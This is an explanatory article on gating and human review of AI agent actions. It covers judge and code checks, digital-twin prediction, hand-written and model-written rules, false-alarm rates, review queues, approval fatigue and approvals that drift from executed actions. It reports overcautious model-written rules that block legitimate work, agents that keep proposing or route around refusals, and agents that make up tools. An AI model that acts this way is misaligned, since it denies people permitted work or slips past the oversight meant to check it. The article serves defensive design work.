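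Finally, a filter drops any question that confidently reports a violation on more than 10% of a tool's logged calls. It removed 17 of the 86 airline questions. The filter assumes that real violations are rare, so a question that flags so many calls must be bad. This is risky when agents often break a particular rule. Yu and colleagues found that the most common violation by unprotected agents was changing records without the required confirmation, and a filter like this could discard the question that catches it.

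When the agent proposes a change, the code runs first, and Kev then estimates the probability of "yes" for each remaining question. An answer counts as "no" only if that probability is 0.05 or less. If Kev gives a probability of 0.2 that the traveller agreed to the new hotel, for example, the gate treats the traveller as having agreed. The threshold reduces false alarms, but it lets through many changes that Kev's estimates suggest are wrong.

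The hand-off check uses a list of steps the agent should try before giving up. It flags a hand-off if a step is probably relevant to the customer's problem and probably not settled, with both thresholds at 0.5. Under the compiler's instructions, a condition nobody has discussed counts as not settled. Without that instruction, a step like "enable roaming, unless the user isn't travelling" looked complete even if the agent had never asked about travel.

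### When the revision budget runs out

JevAct's revision budget lets the host send back a proposed change to records at most twice and a proposed hand-off at most once. After that, the next proposal goes through unchecked.

Suppose the agent proposes the hotel at 750 for booking 17 and the code flags the call. The agent repeats the proposal and the code flags it again. If the agent proposes the same hotel a third time, the change commits and the booking is 50 over budget. The note after the second flag says to reply to the user instead of calling the tool again, but nothing enforces that.

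The limit prevents a faulty check from blocking an agent forever, but it also means that this gate can't guarantee any invariant, even one that the code computes perfectly. An office that wanted the guarantee could apply the limit only to the judge's flags, so that the budget check refuses every violation. It could also reverse the default, so that the booking stays unchanged when the limit is reached.

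### What the tests of JevAct found

The tests compared agents with and without JevAct on three sets of tasks. In τ²-bench's Telecom tasks, the agent helps a customer fix a phone problem, and its main failure is giving up too early. The Airline tasks involve booking, changing and cancelling flights. BFCL tests sequences of tool calls and has no written policy, so JevAct used two general checks there, one of which is whether the user requested the change. Each agent tried every task three times. The table shows results for some of the agents, first without JevAct and then with it.

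| Tasks | Agent | Solved at least once (%) | Solved all three times (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Telecom | GPT-4.1 | 45.6 / 83.3 | 11.4 / 17.5 |
| Telecom | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.8 / 100.0 | 39.5 / 80.7 |
| Telecom | Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.1 / 100.0 | 74.6 / 82.5 |
| Airline | GPT-4.1 | 66.0 / 82.0 | 36.0 / 46.0 |
| Airline | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.0 / 92.0 | 72.0 / 76.0 |
| Airline | gpt-oss-20b | 66.0 / 70.0 | 48.0 / 44.0 |
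| BFCL | GPT-4.1 | 54.0 / 60.2 | 38.2 / 47.8 |
| BFCL | gpt-oss-120b | 57.8 / 54.2 | 39.9 / 47.6 |

All eight agents improved on Telecom, by an average of 16.0 points on the first measure and 16.9 on the second. On Airline, the number of tasks solved all three times rose for four of the six agents and fell for two. On BFCL, all nine agents became more consistent, by 0.1 to 9.6 points, but the number of tasks solved at least once fell for five of them.

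The Telecom gain may depend on how GPT-4.1 behaves as a customer. A language model plays the customer in these tests, and the main results used GPT-4.1. When gpt-oss-120b played the customer instead, the gain disappeared. The share of tasks solved all three times fell by 1.8 points (95% confidence interval for the change, −7.9 to +4.4). Nobody knows which model behaves more like real customers.

The researchers removed parts of the gate in a single run of the Airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, to see which part accounts for its effect.

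| Setup | Tasks solved |
|---|---:|
| No gate | 50.0% |
| Code checks only | 68.0% |
| Judge only | 57.1% |
| Code checks and judge | 72.0% |
| Every change flagged once, right or wrong | 50.0% |

With about 50 tasks, each is worth 2 points, so the full gate beat code alone by only two tasks. Code alone beat no gate by a much larger margin. The last row tests whether a second chance alone improves agents' results, and for GPT-4.1 it didn't.

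In a further test, the share of tasks that another agent, gpt-oss-120b, solved in all three runs rose from 32% to 42% when the gate flagged every change once. The full gate did no better, and neither did flagging changes at random. For this agent, being asked to reconsider seems to have mattered more than what the judge found.

The compiled questions also missed 42 of the 101 wrong calls in a set of 260 labelled airline calls. The questions encode the airline's policy, but a call can follow the policy and still not be what the customer asked for. In the travel office, such a call might book an affordable hotel in the right town when the traveller had asked to stay near the station. Ameur and colleagues addressed a similar problem by comparing arguments with a record of the user's request.

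The threshold lets more mistakes through. On the same 260 calls, Kev caught 32 of the 101 wrong ones and wrongly flagged 2 of the 159 good ones. The smaller Kev-9B had particular trouble with long inputs, catching 2 of 32 wrong calls, compared with 11 for Kev-27B.

### Predicting what an action will do

The budget check is simple because the host can calculate the result of a hotel change exactly. In a chemical plant, a permitted adjustment can cause trouble half an hour later in another part of the process. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compares several gates in a simulated acetone plant. The agent acting as operator can start spare pumps, change production and adjust the targets of automatic controllers. It cannot override the safety system, which shuts the process down if a dangerous limit is reached.

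Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 scenarios with faults such as failed pumps and leaks. With no agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. They then tried agents with these gates:

- **No validation.** The host carries out any command that the plant's interface accepts.
- **Model review.** A second call to the same model approves or rejects the proposal.
- **Predicted effects.** A digital twin, here an exact copy of the simulated plant, runs the proposal forward 30 minutes and compares the outcome with doing nothing.
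- **Rule checks.** Code checks that the agent cites real evidence, names the hazard, has the authority to act and follows the operating procedure.
- **Rule checks and prediction.** The proposal must also pass a 30-minute simulation.

The table shows in how many of the 20 scenarios the plant stopped.

| Agent's model | No validation | Model review | Predicted effects | Rule checks | Rules and prediction |
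|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding on new events | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, on new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, on new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, on new events | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

Model review made things worse in two rows and helped slightly in one. Predicting effects was most useful when GPT-5 nano could intervene every five minutes, which gave it more chances to do damage. Compared with having no agent, the agent in that setup saved an estimated $179,000 with no validation, $135,000 with model review and $260,000 with predicted effects. Most of these sums come from an assumed charge of $20,000 for each stop.

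Prediction helped in one scenario where a drum was leaking. The agent without validation lowered the target for the drum's level. This command was within its permitted range and concerned the right equipment, but it made the controller draw off more liquid, and the plant stopped after about 23 minutes. With no agent, it would have lasted about 46. The gate with the digital twin instead selected a production cut and a higher temperature target, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

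The rule checks worked best with the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. When a single pump failed, this model did nothing without validation, but with the rule checks it started the spare within two and a half minutes. Blocking bad actions can't by itself explain why the model acted. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that filling in the required record and getting feedback on it steered the model towards a usable command.

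They ran each combination once, so differences of one or two stops mean little. The digital twin also matched the plant perfectly, and the plant's clock stopped while the agent and the gate were working, neither of which would be possible with a real plant. When GPT-5 nano was deciding on new events, a decision took an average of 118 seconds with the twin, 28 with the rule checks and 8 with no validation. All the models were small, so the results are weak evidence of how well a leading model would review proposals.

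JevAct and OperAItor differ in what happens when the agent runs out of revisions. In OperAItor, the agent can make up to four proposals per decision. If model review or the rule checks reject them all, the host issues no new command. With the digital twin, the host may still use the best rejected proposal if the simulation shows that it beats doing nothing. That is reasonable in a plant with a fault, where doing nothing can be the most dangerous choice. Booking 17 is safe if it is left unchanged, so the office has no such reason to accept a rejected hotel.

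### Rules written by people and by models

JevAct relies on a model to write its checks. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, instead offer a small language in which people can write rules themselves. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. A budget rule for the travel office could look like this:

```
rule @hotel_budget
trigger change_hotel
check !within_budget
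enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". A developer writes `within_budget` as an ordinary function. A rule's response can be to stop the agent, ask the user, run a predefined action or have the model reconsider. In the paper's example, the user must confirm a bank transfer if the recipient isn't a family member. Each rule can have its own response, which gives the office more control than JevAct does. The office could stop over-budget changes and only ask about unusual hotels.

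Wang and colleagues wrote rules for three types of agent. With the rules, a simulated household robot carried out none of the dangerous instructions in ten categories of hazard. Without them, it carried out 78.57% of the instructions in one category, which covered breaking and dropping things. The rules lowered its success rate on safe tasks only slightly, from 58.62% to 54.26%. They also intercepted more than 90% of a coding agent's risky programs and kept a simulated car within the law in all eight test scenarios.

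These are good results, but the authors wrote the rules from descriptions of the same types of risk they tested. Hand-written rules do much worse on dangers their writers didn't anticipate. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), a study of agents that go wrong over long tasks, used a short set of AgentSpec rules as a comparison. The rules covered deleting files, sending data out and opening system files, but the failures in the study were things like an agent gradually rewriting its own goal, which a rule about file deletion can't catch.

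Having a model write the rules saves work but introduces new errors. Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 for robot rules, and it turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids into a ban on all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering houseplants. Its driving rule for avoiding collisions made the car brake suddenly whenever anything came within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusted the following and overtaking distances. o1's driving rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios.

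Yu and colleagues had a model extract candidate rules from two policies, and found that 37% of the rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop had structural defects that made them unworkable. The shop's policy required the agent to identify the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two tools for identifying customers, so no conversation could start. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight's status.

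Simple code can find many of these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments. Replaying old conversations against the rules can find others. A phone company's policy required checking that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue. In a replay of successful conversations, that rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

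After these repairs, the gate cut violations from 66.3% to 2.6% of the airline agent's changes and from 30.8% to 6.9% of the shop agent's. The airline agent made 116 changes, down from 353, because the gate refused so many, but it still completed slightly more tasks. In the shop, 21 of the 40 remaining violations involved two clauses for which the model had never produced a rule. As with JevAct's 42 wrong calls, the gate could enforce only written rules.

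### How many flags are right

A gate that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms if wrong proposals are rare. Suppose the travel office's agent makes 1,000 proposals and 3% of them are wrong. The gate catches 90% of the wrong proposals and also flags 5% of the correct ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong proposals | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Good proposals | 48.5 | 921.5 | 970 |
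| All proposals | 75.5 | 924.5 | 1,000 |

The gate raises about 76 flags, and only 27 of them, or about 36%, are right. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), on predicting violent crime, describes this as a familiar problem in medicine, where even a good test for a rare condition can give many false alarms. The general formula for the share of flags that are right is:

pr / (pr + (1 − p)q)

where p is the share of proposals that are wrong, r is the share of those that the gate catches, and q is the share of good proposals that it flags.

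The gate still helps, cutting the error rate from 3% to about 0.3%, because only 3 of the roughly 925 proposals that pass are wrong. But catching more errors would hardly increase the share of flags that are correct. Even if the gate caught all 30 errors, that share would rise to only 38%. Reducing wrong flags from 5% of good proposals to 1% would raise it to 74%.

The same calculation applies to JevAct's test results. On the 260 labelled calls, 32 of Kev's 34 flags were right, or 94%. But 39% of the 260 calls were wrong, far more than most offices would tolerate from an agent. If Kev performed equally well on 1,000 proposals of which 3% were wrong, it would catch about 10 of the 30 wrong ones and flag about 12 good ones, so fewer than half its flags would be right. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two false alarms.

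An average for the whole gate can also hide a bad rule. Reddy and colleagues checked their four airline rules separately. The rule on cancellations fired 161 times and was right every time, while another was right only 5% of the time. An office should count right and wrong flags for each rule so it can fix or remove bad rules without weakening the rest.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the host responds to it. If the host returns the proposal to the agent, the false alarm may add only one extra reply. In a JevAct test that flagged every one of GPT-4.1's changes once, the agent solved as many tasks as it had with no gate. AgentSpec's "stop" response ends the task, so a false alarm there prevents the agent from finishing the job. If the office in this example sent every flag to a manager, the manager would have to make 76 decisions to catch 27 mistakes.

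## Sending undecided proposals to review and logging capability gaps

The travel office can sort the proposals that don't pass its checks into four cases and send only the undecided ones to a manager for review. Sending every flag would waste most of the manager's time, because nearly two-thirds of the flags in the example of 1,000 proposals were false alarms, and an agent can often correct a real fault by itself.

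| Case | Example for booking 17 | What the host does |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | The agent tries to email the traveller's passport scan to an unknown address | Refuses and logs the attempt |
| Faulty but fixable | The new hotel takes the booking 50 over budget | Returns the proposal to the agent with the reason |
| Undecided | The hotel hasn't confirmed its price, or the rate is non-refundable and needs a manager's approval | Holds the proposal until the price arrives or the manager decides |
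| Impossible to express | The traveller wants two departments to share the hotel bill | Logs a capability gap and tells the staff member |

If the host returns an undecided proposal as faulty, the agent may give up a good hotel. If it sends a fixable proposal to a manager, the manager repeats a subtraction the code has already done. If it treats a capability gap as a fault, the agent keeps rewording a request that no available action can carry out.

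Developers can do most of this sorting when they write the checks. *SARC* (2026), a framework for specifying what agents may do, gives every rule its own response, as AgentSpec does. One possible response is to escalate the action to a person. In the travel office, the "over budget" rule would return the proposal and the "no confirmed price" rule would hold it.

### Which proposals need a person

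A review is worth its cost if it prevents a larger loss on average. Let *p* be the chance that a proposal is wrong and *L* the loss that would remain after the office had undone what it could. Let *d* be the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer catches, and *c* the cost of a review. The office should then send the proposal to review if:

pdL > c

Reversibility and the size of the possible harm determine *L*. The source of the request and any doubt in the checks affect *p*. A request from a staff member is less likely to be wrong than one the agent found in a stranger's email, and a model's low-confidence judgment that the traveller agreed leaves more doubt than a signed form.

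Suppose a review costs 5 in the manager's time and catches half of all errors. From its log, the office estimates that 3% of proposals are wrong when a staff member made the request and the checks were clear. When the request came from outside or a check was doubtful, 40% are wrong. The formula gives these routes:

| Loss left after undoing the change | Staff request and clear checks | Outside request or doubtful check |
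|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 | Commit | Commit |
| 25 to 333 | Commit | Review |
| Over 333 | Review | Review |

The system commits a booking for a room at 650 with free cancellation without review if a staff member asked for it, but sends a booking for a non-refundable room at the same price to the manager. The table applies only to proposals that have already passed exact checks such as the budget. It leaves out harms that are hard to put a monetary value on, such as revealing where a traveller is staying, so the office may want to review every proposal that could cause them.

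Claude Code uses a coarser rule in its auto mode, where a model reviews risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. Read-only tools and actions the user's settings allow run immediately. Edits to project files also run immediately, because the user can review and reverse them through version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the reviewing model. If that model blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to take over. JevAct instead lets the next proposal through unchecked when its revision budget runs out.

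Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) lists some actions that the reviewing model should never approve, even if the user asks for them, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Routing proposals by recorded facts, such as a cancellation fee, is more reliable than routing them by a general impression of risk. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes and label 125 actions by a coding agent. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, while the "cautious" one called only 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than these simulated ones did.

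### How the queue's load sets the delay

A reviewer who can keep up on average may still have a long queue, because proposals arrive unevenly. The simplest model gives the mean time from a proposal's arrival to its decision as:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

Here λ is the number of proposals that arrive for review each hour, and μ is the number the reviewer can handle in an hour. The formula assumes that one reviewer takes proposals in order of arrival, and that proposals arrive independently at a steady average rate. Review times must follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The formula also assumes that no proposal leaves the queue early, that λ is less than μ, and that the queue has been running long enough to settle.

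The formula follows from two facts. On average, *N* others are waiting or under review when a new proposal arrives, and each review takes 1/μ, so the proposal's total time is W = (N + 1)/μ. By Little's law, a general result about queues, N = λW. Substituting for *N* gives W = (λW + 1)/μ, which rearranges to the formula above.

A manager who handles 12 proposals an hour spends five minutes on each. If the agent makes 60 proposals an hour and the host sends 15% to review, nine arrive each hour. The mean time in review is then 1/(12 − 9) of an hour, or 20 minutes, of which 15 are spent waiting.

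| Share sent to review | Arrivals per hour | Mean time to a decision | Mean number in the queue, including the one under review |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 6 | 10 minutes | 1 |
| 15% | 9 | 20 minutes | 3 |
| 18.3% | 11 | 1 hour | 11 |
| 20% | 12 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Increasing arrivals from nine to eleven an hour triples the delay. A slightly stricter check can therefore cause a large backlog, which is why *SARC* treats the escalation rule and the number of reviewers as a single decision. It also gives the formula for several reviewers who share a queue. At nine arrivals an hour, adding a second manager cuts the mean wait before a review starts from 15 minutes to about 49 seconds.

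Real queues are usually worse than the formula predicts, because an agent may send twenty proposals at once and managers aren't always available. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that capping review time protects the reviewer's attention but doesn't limit the backlog. If nine hours of review work arrive each day and the office allows eight, the backlog grows by an hour a day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and, when the load exceeds it, slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers.

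Faster agents don't necessarily shorten the queue. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), AI can cut the average human time per task and still lengthen the average wait. AI relieves an overloaded team only if it reduces the total human attention the work requires, including time spent on checking and corrections.

### What reviewers miss

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve prompts without reading them properly after seeing many of them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and an earlier Anthropic article reported 93%. Neither figure shows how many errors users miss, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the actions were safe. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, so they do object to some kinds of request.

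The same article reports a controlled test that measured missed errors directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, changed one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

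The testers also added little to what the model caught. Auto mode let 116 of the commands through, and the testers rejected only 6 of those, or about 5%. An office that had a tired reviewer check what a model let through would gain much less than if the two made unrelated mistakes.

Anthropic makes the product and ran the test, and the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. People may read more carefully when their own work could be lost. But the commands were obviously dangerous, so the result is still strong evidence that a prompt can fail to make people look at them.

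In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous requests, found a much higher miss rate, partly because auto mode didn't check some file edits.

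Users who write their own routing rules don't necessarily get better protection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. One group approved each action, another relied on a model's review, and a third set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action, such as spending money.

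The group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the model. People in this group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Their rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but writing the rules took much of the time this saved.

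Yan knew which actions were excessive, so the study measures misses. But some participants may simply have liked an extra action nobody asked for, and nothing real was at stake. The lesson for the travel office is to give each routing rule a definite outcome wherever possible, because "ask the manager" only postpones the decision.

Approval prompts can also leave out what a reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the reports, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, permits whatever code is in that script. These are all reports of failures, so they show how reviews go wrong but not how often.

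### What happens when the volume of work doubles

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers to double their output with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output per developer nearly doubled after ten months. Total pull requests reached 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only to 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

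The company avoided an endless queue mostly by having people review a smaller share of pull requests. That share fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Reviews with a written comment fell from about 39% to 21% of pull requests. The typical reviewer wrote about as many commented reviews as before but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment.

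Reviewers had less time for each change, but these figures don't measure how many errors they missed. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and AI-written changes weren't followed by more bug fixes than usual. Both measures count only problems that somebody noticed. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, but they can't rule out hidden defects or code that will be harder to maintain. They also studied only one company, which had generous AI budgets.

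*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in a wider survey of open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few very active contributors.

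### Evidence from Wikipedia

Several Wikipedia editions hold back edits from less trusted users until a volunteer has reviewed them, and show readers the last approved version in the meantime. English Wikipedia uses a similar system, Pending Changes, on a much smaller scale. These systems route edits to review according to who made them. On German Wikipedia, the software automatically promotes an editor to trusted status after at least 300 edits, 30 of them with comments.

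*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 Wikipedia language editions in the year before and the year after they adopted prepublication moderation. The study counted edits that readers could see and editors later reversed. For people without accounts, this number fell immediately by 1.78 standard deviations, a very large drop relative to the usual monthly variation. Some people without accounts seem to have contributed less, but the effects on the amount and quality of editing were moderate at most.

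The study shows that holding edits back protects readers from errors that editors find. If reviewers had approved many bad edits that others later reversed, the count would have stayed high. But the count misses false statements that a reviewer approved and nobody else noticed, so the study can't measure how often reviewers miss errors. The system also needed a lot of volunteer time. In 2017, Wikipedia stopped adding it to new editions because of technical problems and staffing costs.

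### When more review makes things worse

If reviewers get worse as they tire, sending them more proposals can let more errors through. Turan simulated this with a reviewer who catches everything for the first *C* reviews and then loses accuracy. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With C = 25, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions after 35 reviews and 20% after 65. In the simulation, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system sent every action to this reviewer, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions.

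This result follows from the fatigue curve assumed in the simulation, which involved no people. Anthropic's testers got worse over a session, as Turan assumed, but they started at 17%, while Turan's reviewer started at 100%. If *d* is 0.136 instead of 0.5 in the office's formula, reviewing a non-refundable room at 650 is worth only about 2.65, less than the review costs. The office would then do better to improve the review or require a refundable rate than to send more proposals to the same tired manager.

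An office can measure what its reviewers miss by adding deliberately faulty proposals to the queue and counting how many they catch. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends this, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a similar recommendation. The host must ensure that a planted proposal can never commit. If a manager catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be between about 48% and 85%. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and choosing ones who don't benefit from an approval.

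### Deferring a proposal

When the host defers a proposal, it stores enough information for someone else to resolve it. Suppose H208 hasn't confirmed its price of 650. The record for booking 17 would contain the proposed change, the reason for deferral ("price not confirmed") and the event that would settle it, a reply from the hotel. It would also list the versions the agent had read, the staff member responsible and an expiry time of 18:00, when the hotel will release the room. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise says that every escalation should identify a responsible owner and the state it has paused.

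The reason matters because the action itself may not contain the information a reviewer needs, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. "Change the hotel to H208" looks routine to a manager who doesn't know the price is unconfirmed.

At 14:00 the hotel confirms the price, but by then a colleague has added a rail ticket for 60. The change would now bring the total to 1,210, which is 10 over budget. The host should therefore rerun all the reference and rule checks before resuming a deferred proposal. Here it would return the proposal to the agent as faulty but fixable. The host also has to rerun the checks after a manager approves a proposal, because the booking may have changed while the manager was deciding.

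If nobody answers before the expiry time, the safest default is usually to deny the proposal. If silence counted as approval, proposals would go through unreviewed whenever the queue was overloaded. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a paused agent should resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. In an example from *SARC*, the host holds any purchase order of at least €50,000 for up to 600 seconds and denies it if no manager has replied.

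The expiry time has to suit how long proposals spend in the queue. In the simple queueing model, the share of proposals that take longer than time *t* is e^(−t/W), where W is the mean time. With a mean of 20 minutes, about 5% would take more than an hour, but with a mean of an hour, about 37% would. A ten-minute limit would deny about 61% of proposals even in the faster queue. The real shares would be somewhat lower, because each expired proposal leaves the queue and shortens the wait for the rest.

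Denial can cause harm. If the traveller arrives tonight and has no room, letting the proposal expire could leave them stranded. For urgent cases, the host should alert a second manager well before the deadline.

The agent may also try to get around the delay. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, notes that agents are designed to look for other paths after a refusal. If the agent proposes H208 again or tries to enter it through another action, the host should link the new proposal to the one awaiting review. Otherwise two managers might decide the same question differently.

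### The capability-gap log

A deferred proposal can eventually commit, but a capability gap stays open until somebody changes the software. When the traveller asks for two departments to share the hotel bill, the host could record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | "Charge half the hotel to Sales and half to Research" |
| Booking and requester | Booking 17; the staff member who passed on the request |
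| What is missing | An action that splits a bill |
| Nearest existing action | Change the department that pays |
| Why it won't do | It accepts only one department |
| What happened instead | The accounts team split the bill by hand |
| Owner and status | Booking software team; open |

The host can offer the agent an action for reporting gaps. Before anyone builds a new action in response to a report, the host or a developer should check that no existing action would have worked.

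Suppose one month's log contains eight requests to split a bill. The developers could add a "split bill" action that takes the booking, its expected version, the departments and their shares. Its handler would enforce the new invariant that the shares add up to the whole bill. The eight requests would serve as test cases, and the office could close their log entries once the tests pass.

Other gaps need a new check. Suppose travellers often ask for a hotel without stairs. The agent can already change the hotel, but the host can't check whether the new one is suitable. The office could add step-free access to the hotel list and have the host check it whenever a traveller needs it. Until then, those proposals should go to a person. A request that comes up once a year may not justify new software, and staff can keep handling it by hand.

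An error log records failures of actions the agent already has, for example when the hotel's system times out, and the remedy is to repair or retry the action. But a capability gap may produce no error. If the agent writes "split between Sales and Research" in the booking's notes, the call succeeds, and the accounts team charges the full cost to one department.

No published study has measured whether a capability-gap log leads to better actions or fewer improvised ones. The closest evidence is on whether models detect that something is missing, which is an earlier step.

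### Whether models notice a missing tool

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, a widely used test of tool calls, includes "irrelevance" tasks, where the model should not call a tool. Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) point out in *When2Call* that these tasks check only whether the model makes a call, so a model that makes up an answer passes just like one that admits it lacks the right tool. It is also easy to tell that the right tool is missing, because the available ones often have little to do with the question.

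When2Call uses closer mismatches, such as asking for a student's grades when the only tool retrieves student records. It distinguishes four responses: calling a tool, asking for missing information, saying that the available tools can't answer the question, and answering directly. A direct answer is always wrong because every question needs a tool. In the travel office, a request for missing information would lead to a deferral, and a response that no tool fits would go into the gap log.

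GPT-4o chose the right response 61.3% of the time, although it scored 83.8% on BFCL's irrelevance tasks. When it had no tools, it still tried to call one in 26% of cases. These are old models, and the study shows that training can help. An 8-billion-parameter model's rate of inventing tools fell from 19% to 1.2% after Ross and colleagues trained it to prefer the right response over a wrong one. Training it only on correct examples made it too cautious, and its score on ordinary tool calls fell from 62.2% to 57.5%, a drop that the preference method avoided.

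Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested newer models on 1,036 tasks made impossible by removing tools. To choose which tools to remove, they ran three models on solvable tasks from BFCL and three other test sets and found the tools that every successful run had used. People checked 283 of the resulting tasks and confirmed that 94.7% were impossible. Each tested model had to judge whether a task was feasible before starting it, and stop if it wasn't.

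The table shows how often some of the models wrongly continued.

| Model | Tasks from BFCL | All four test sets |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 23.8% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.8% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 25.8% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 28.8% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.7% | 73.9% |

The rate of continuing varied widely between kinds of task. On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, which involve long conversations and changing records, DeepSeek-V4-Pro continued 93.5% of the time. These tasks most resemble the travel office's work. Failed attempts also used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping early. The study is from May 2026, and today's strongest models may do better.

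Some of the apparent mistakes produced correct answers. Cheng and colleagues examined 100 cases where a model completed an "impossible" task and found that in 91 it had answered without calling any of the required tools, perhaps because it had seen the public test data in training. A model can't rely on memorized answers for a real task such as splitting a hotel bill.

Having one model plan the task before another carried it out reduced the rate of wrongly continuing. With Qwen3.5-122B-A10B as the planner and GPT-OSS-120B carrying out the plan, the rate was 2.6%, compared with 57.8% when Qwen worked alone. The planner has to list the capabilities a task needs before either model calls a tool, which probably makes a missing one easier to notice. But a planner that stopped every task would score 0% on this measure, so the office would also have to count how often its planner stops tasks that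 the available actions can handle.

Even with a good planner, the log will contain only the gaps an agent detects. To find the others, staff can check successful calls for signs of workarounds, such as billing instructions in a notes field.

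## What an approval covers and what a reviewer may change

A manager who approves a proposal from the review queue agrees to one particular change. For example, approval of a non-refundable room at H208 for booking 17, at a price of 650, doesn't extend to another hotel, a higher price or a second booking. The host has to enforce those limits when the change commits, because the manager is no longer reviewing it by then.

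### How approvals and actions come apart

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories for the coding agents Cursor and Claude Code and the general-purpose agent OpenClaw. The vendors have since fixed all 17. In 12 of them, the product did something outside what the user had approved, even though nothing had changed since the approval. For example, one product showed the user a command without some of its arguments.

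In the other five, the approval remained valid after the facts behind it had changed. A script that a user had approved could still run after somebody rewrote it, and an action waiting in a queue went ahead after the operator had tightened the policy. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection gives examples of how approvals fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

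The software that developers use to build agents often has the same weakness. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten such programs and could test eight approval mechanisms to see whether each approval covered only the exact action approved. Three passed and one passed partly. In the other four, the action could change between approval and execution. They model a better approval on the European rule for online payments, which ties a customer's confirmation code to the amount and the payee, so that the code stops working if either changes.

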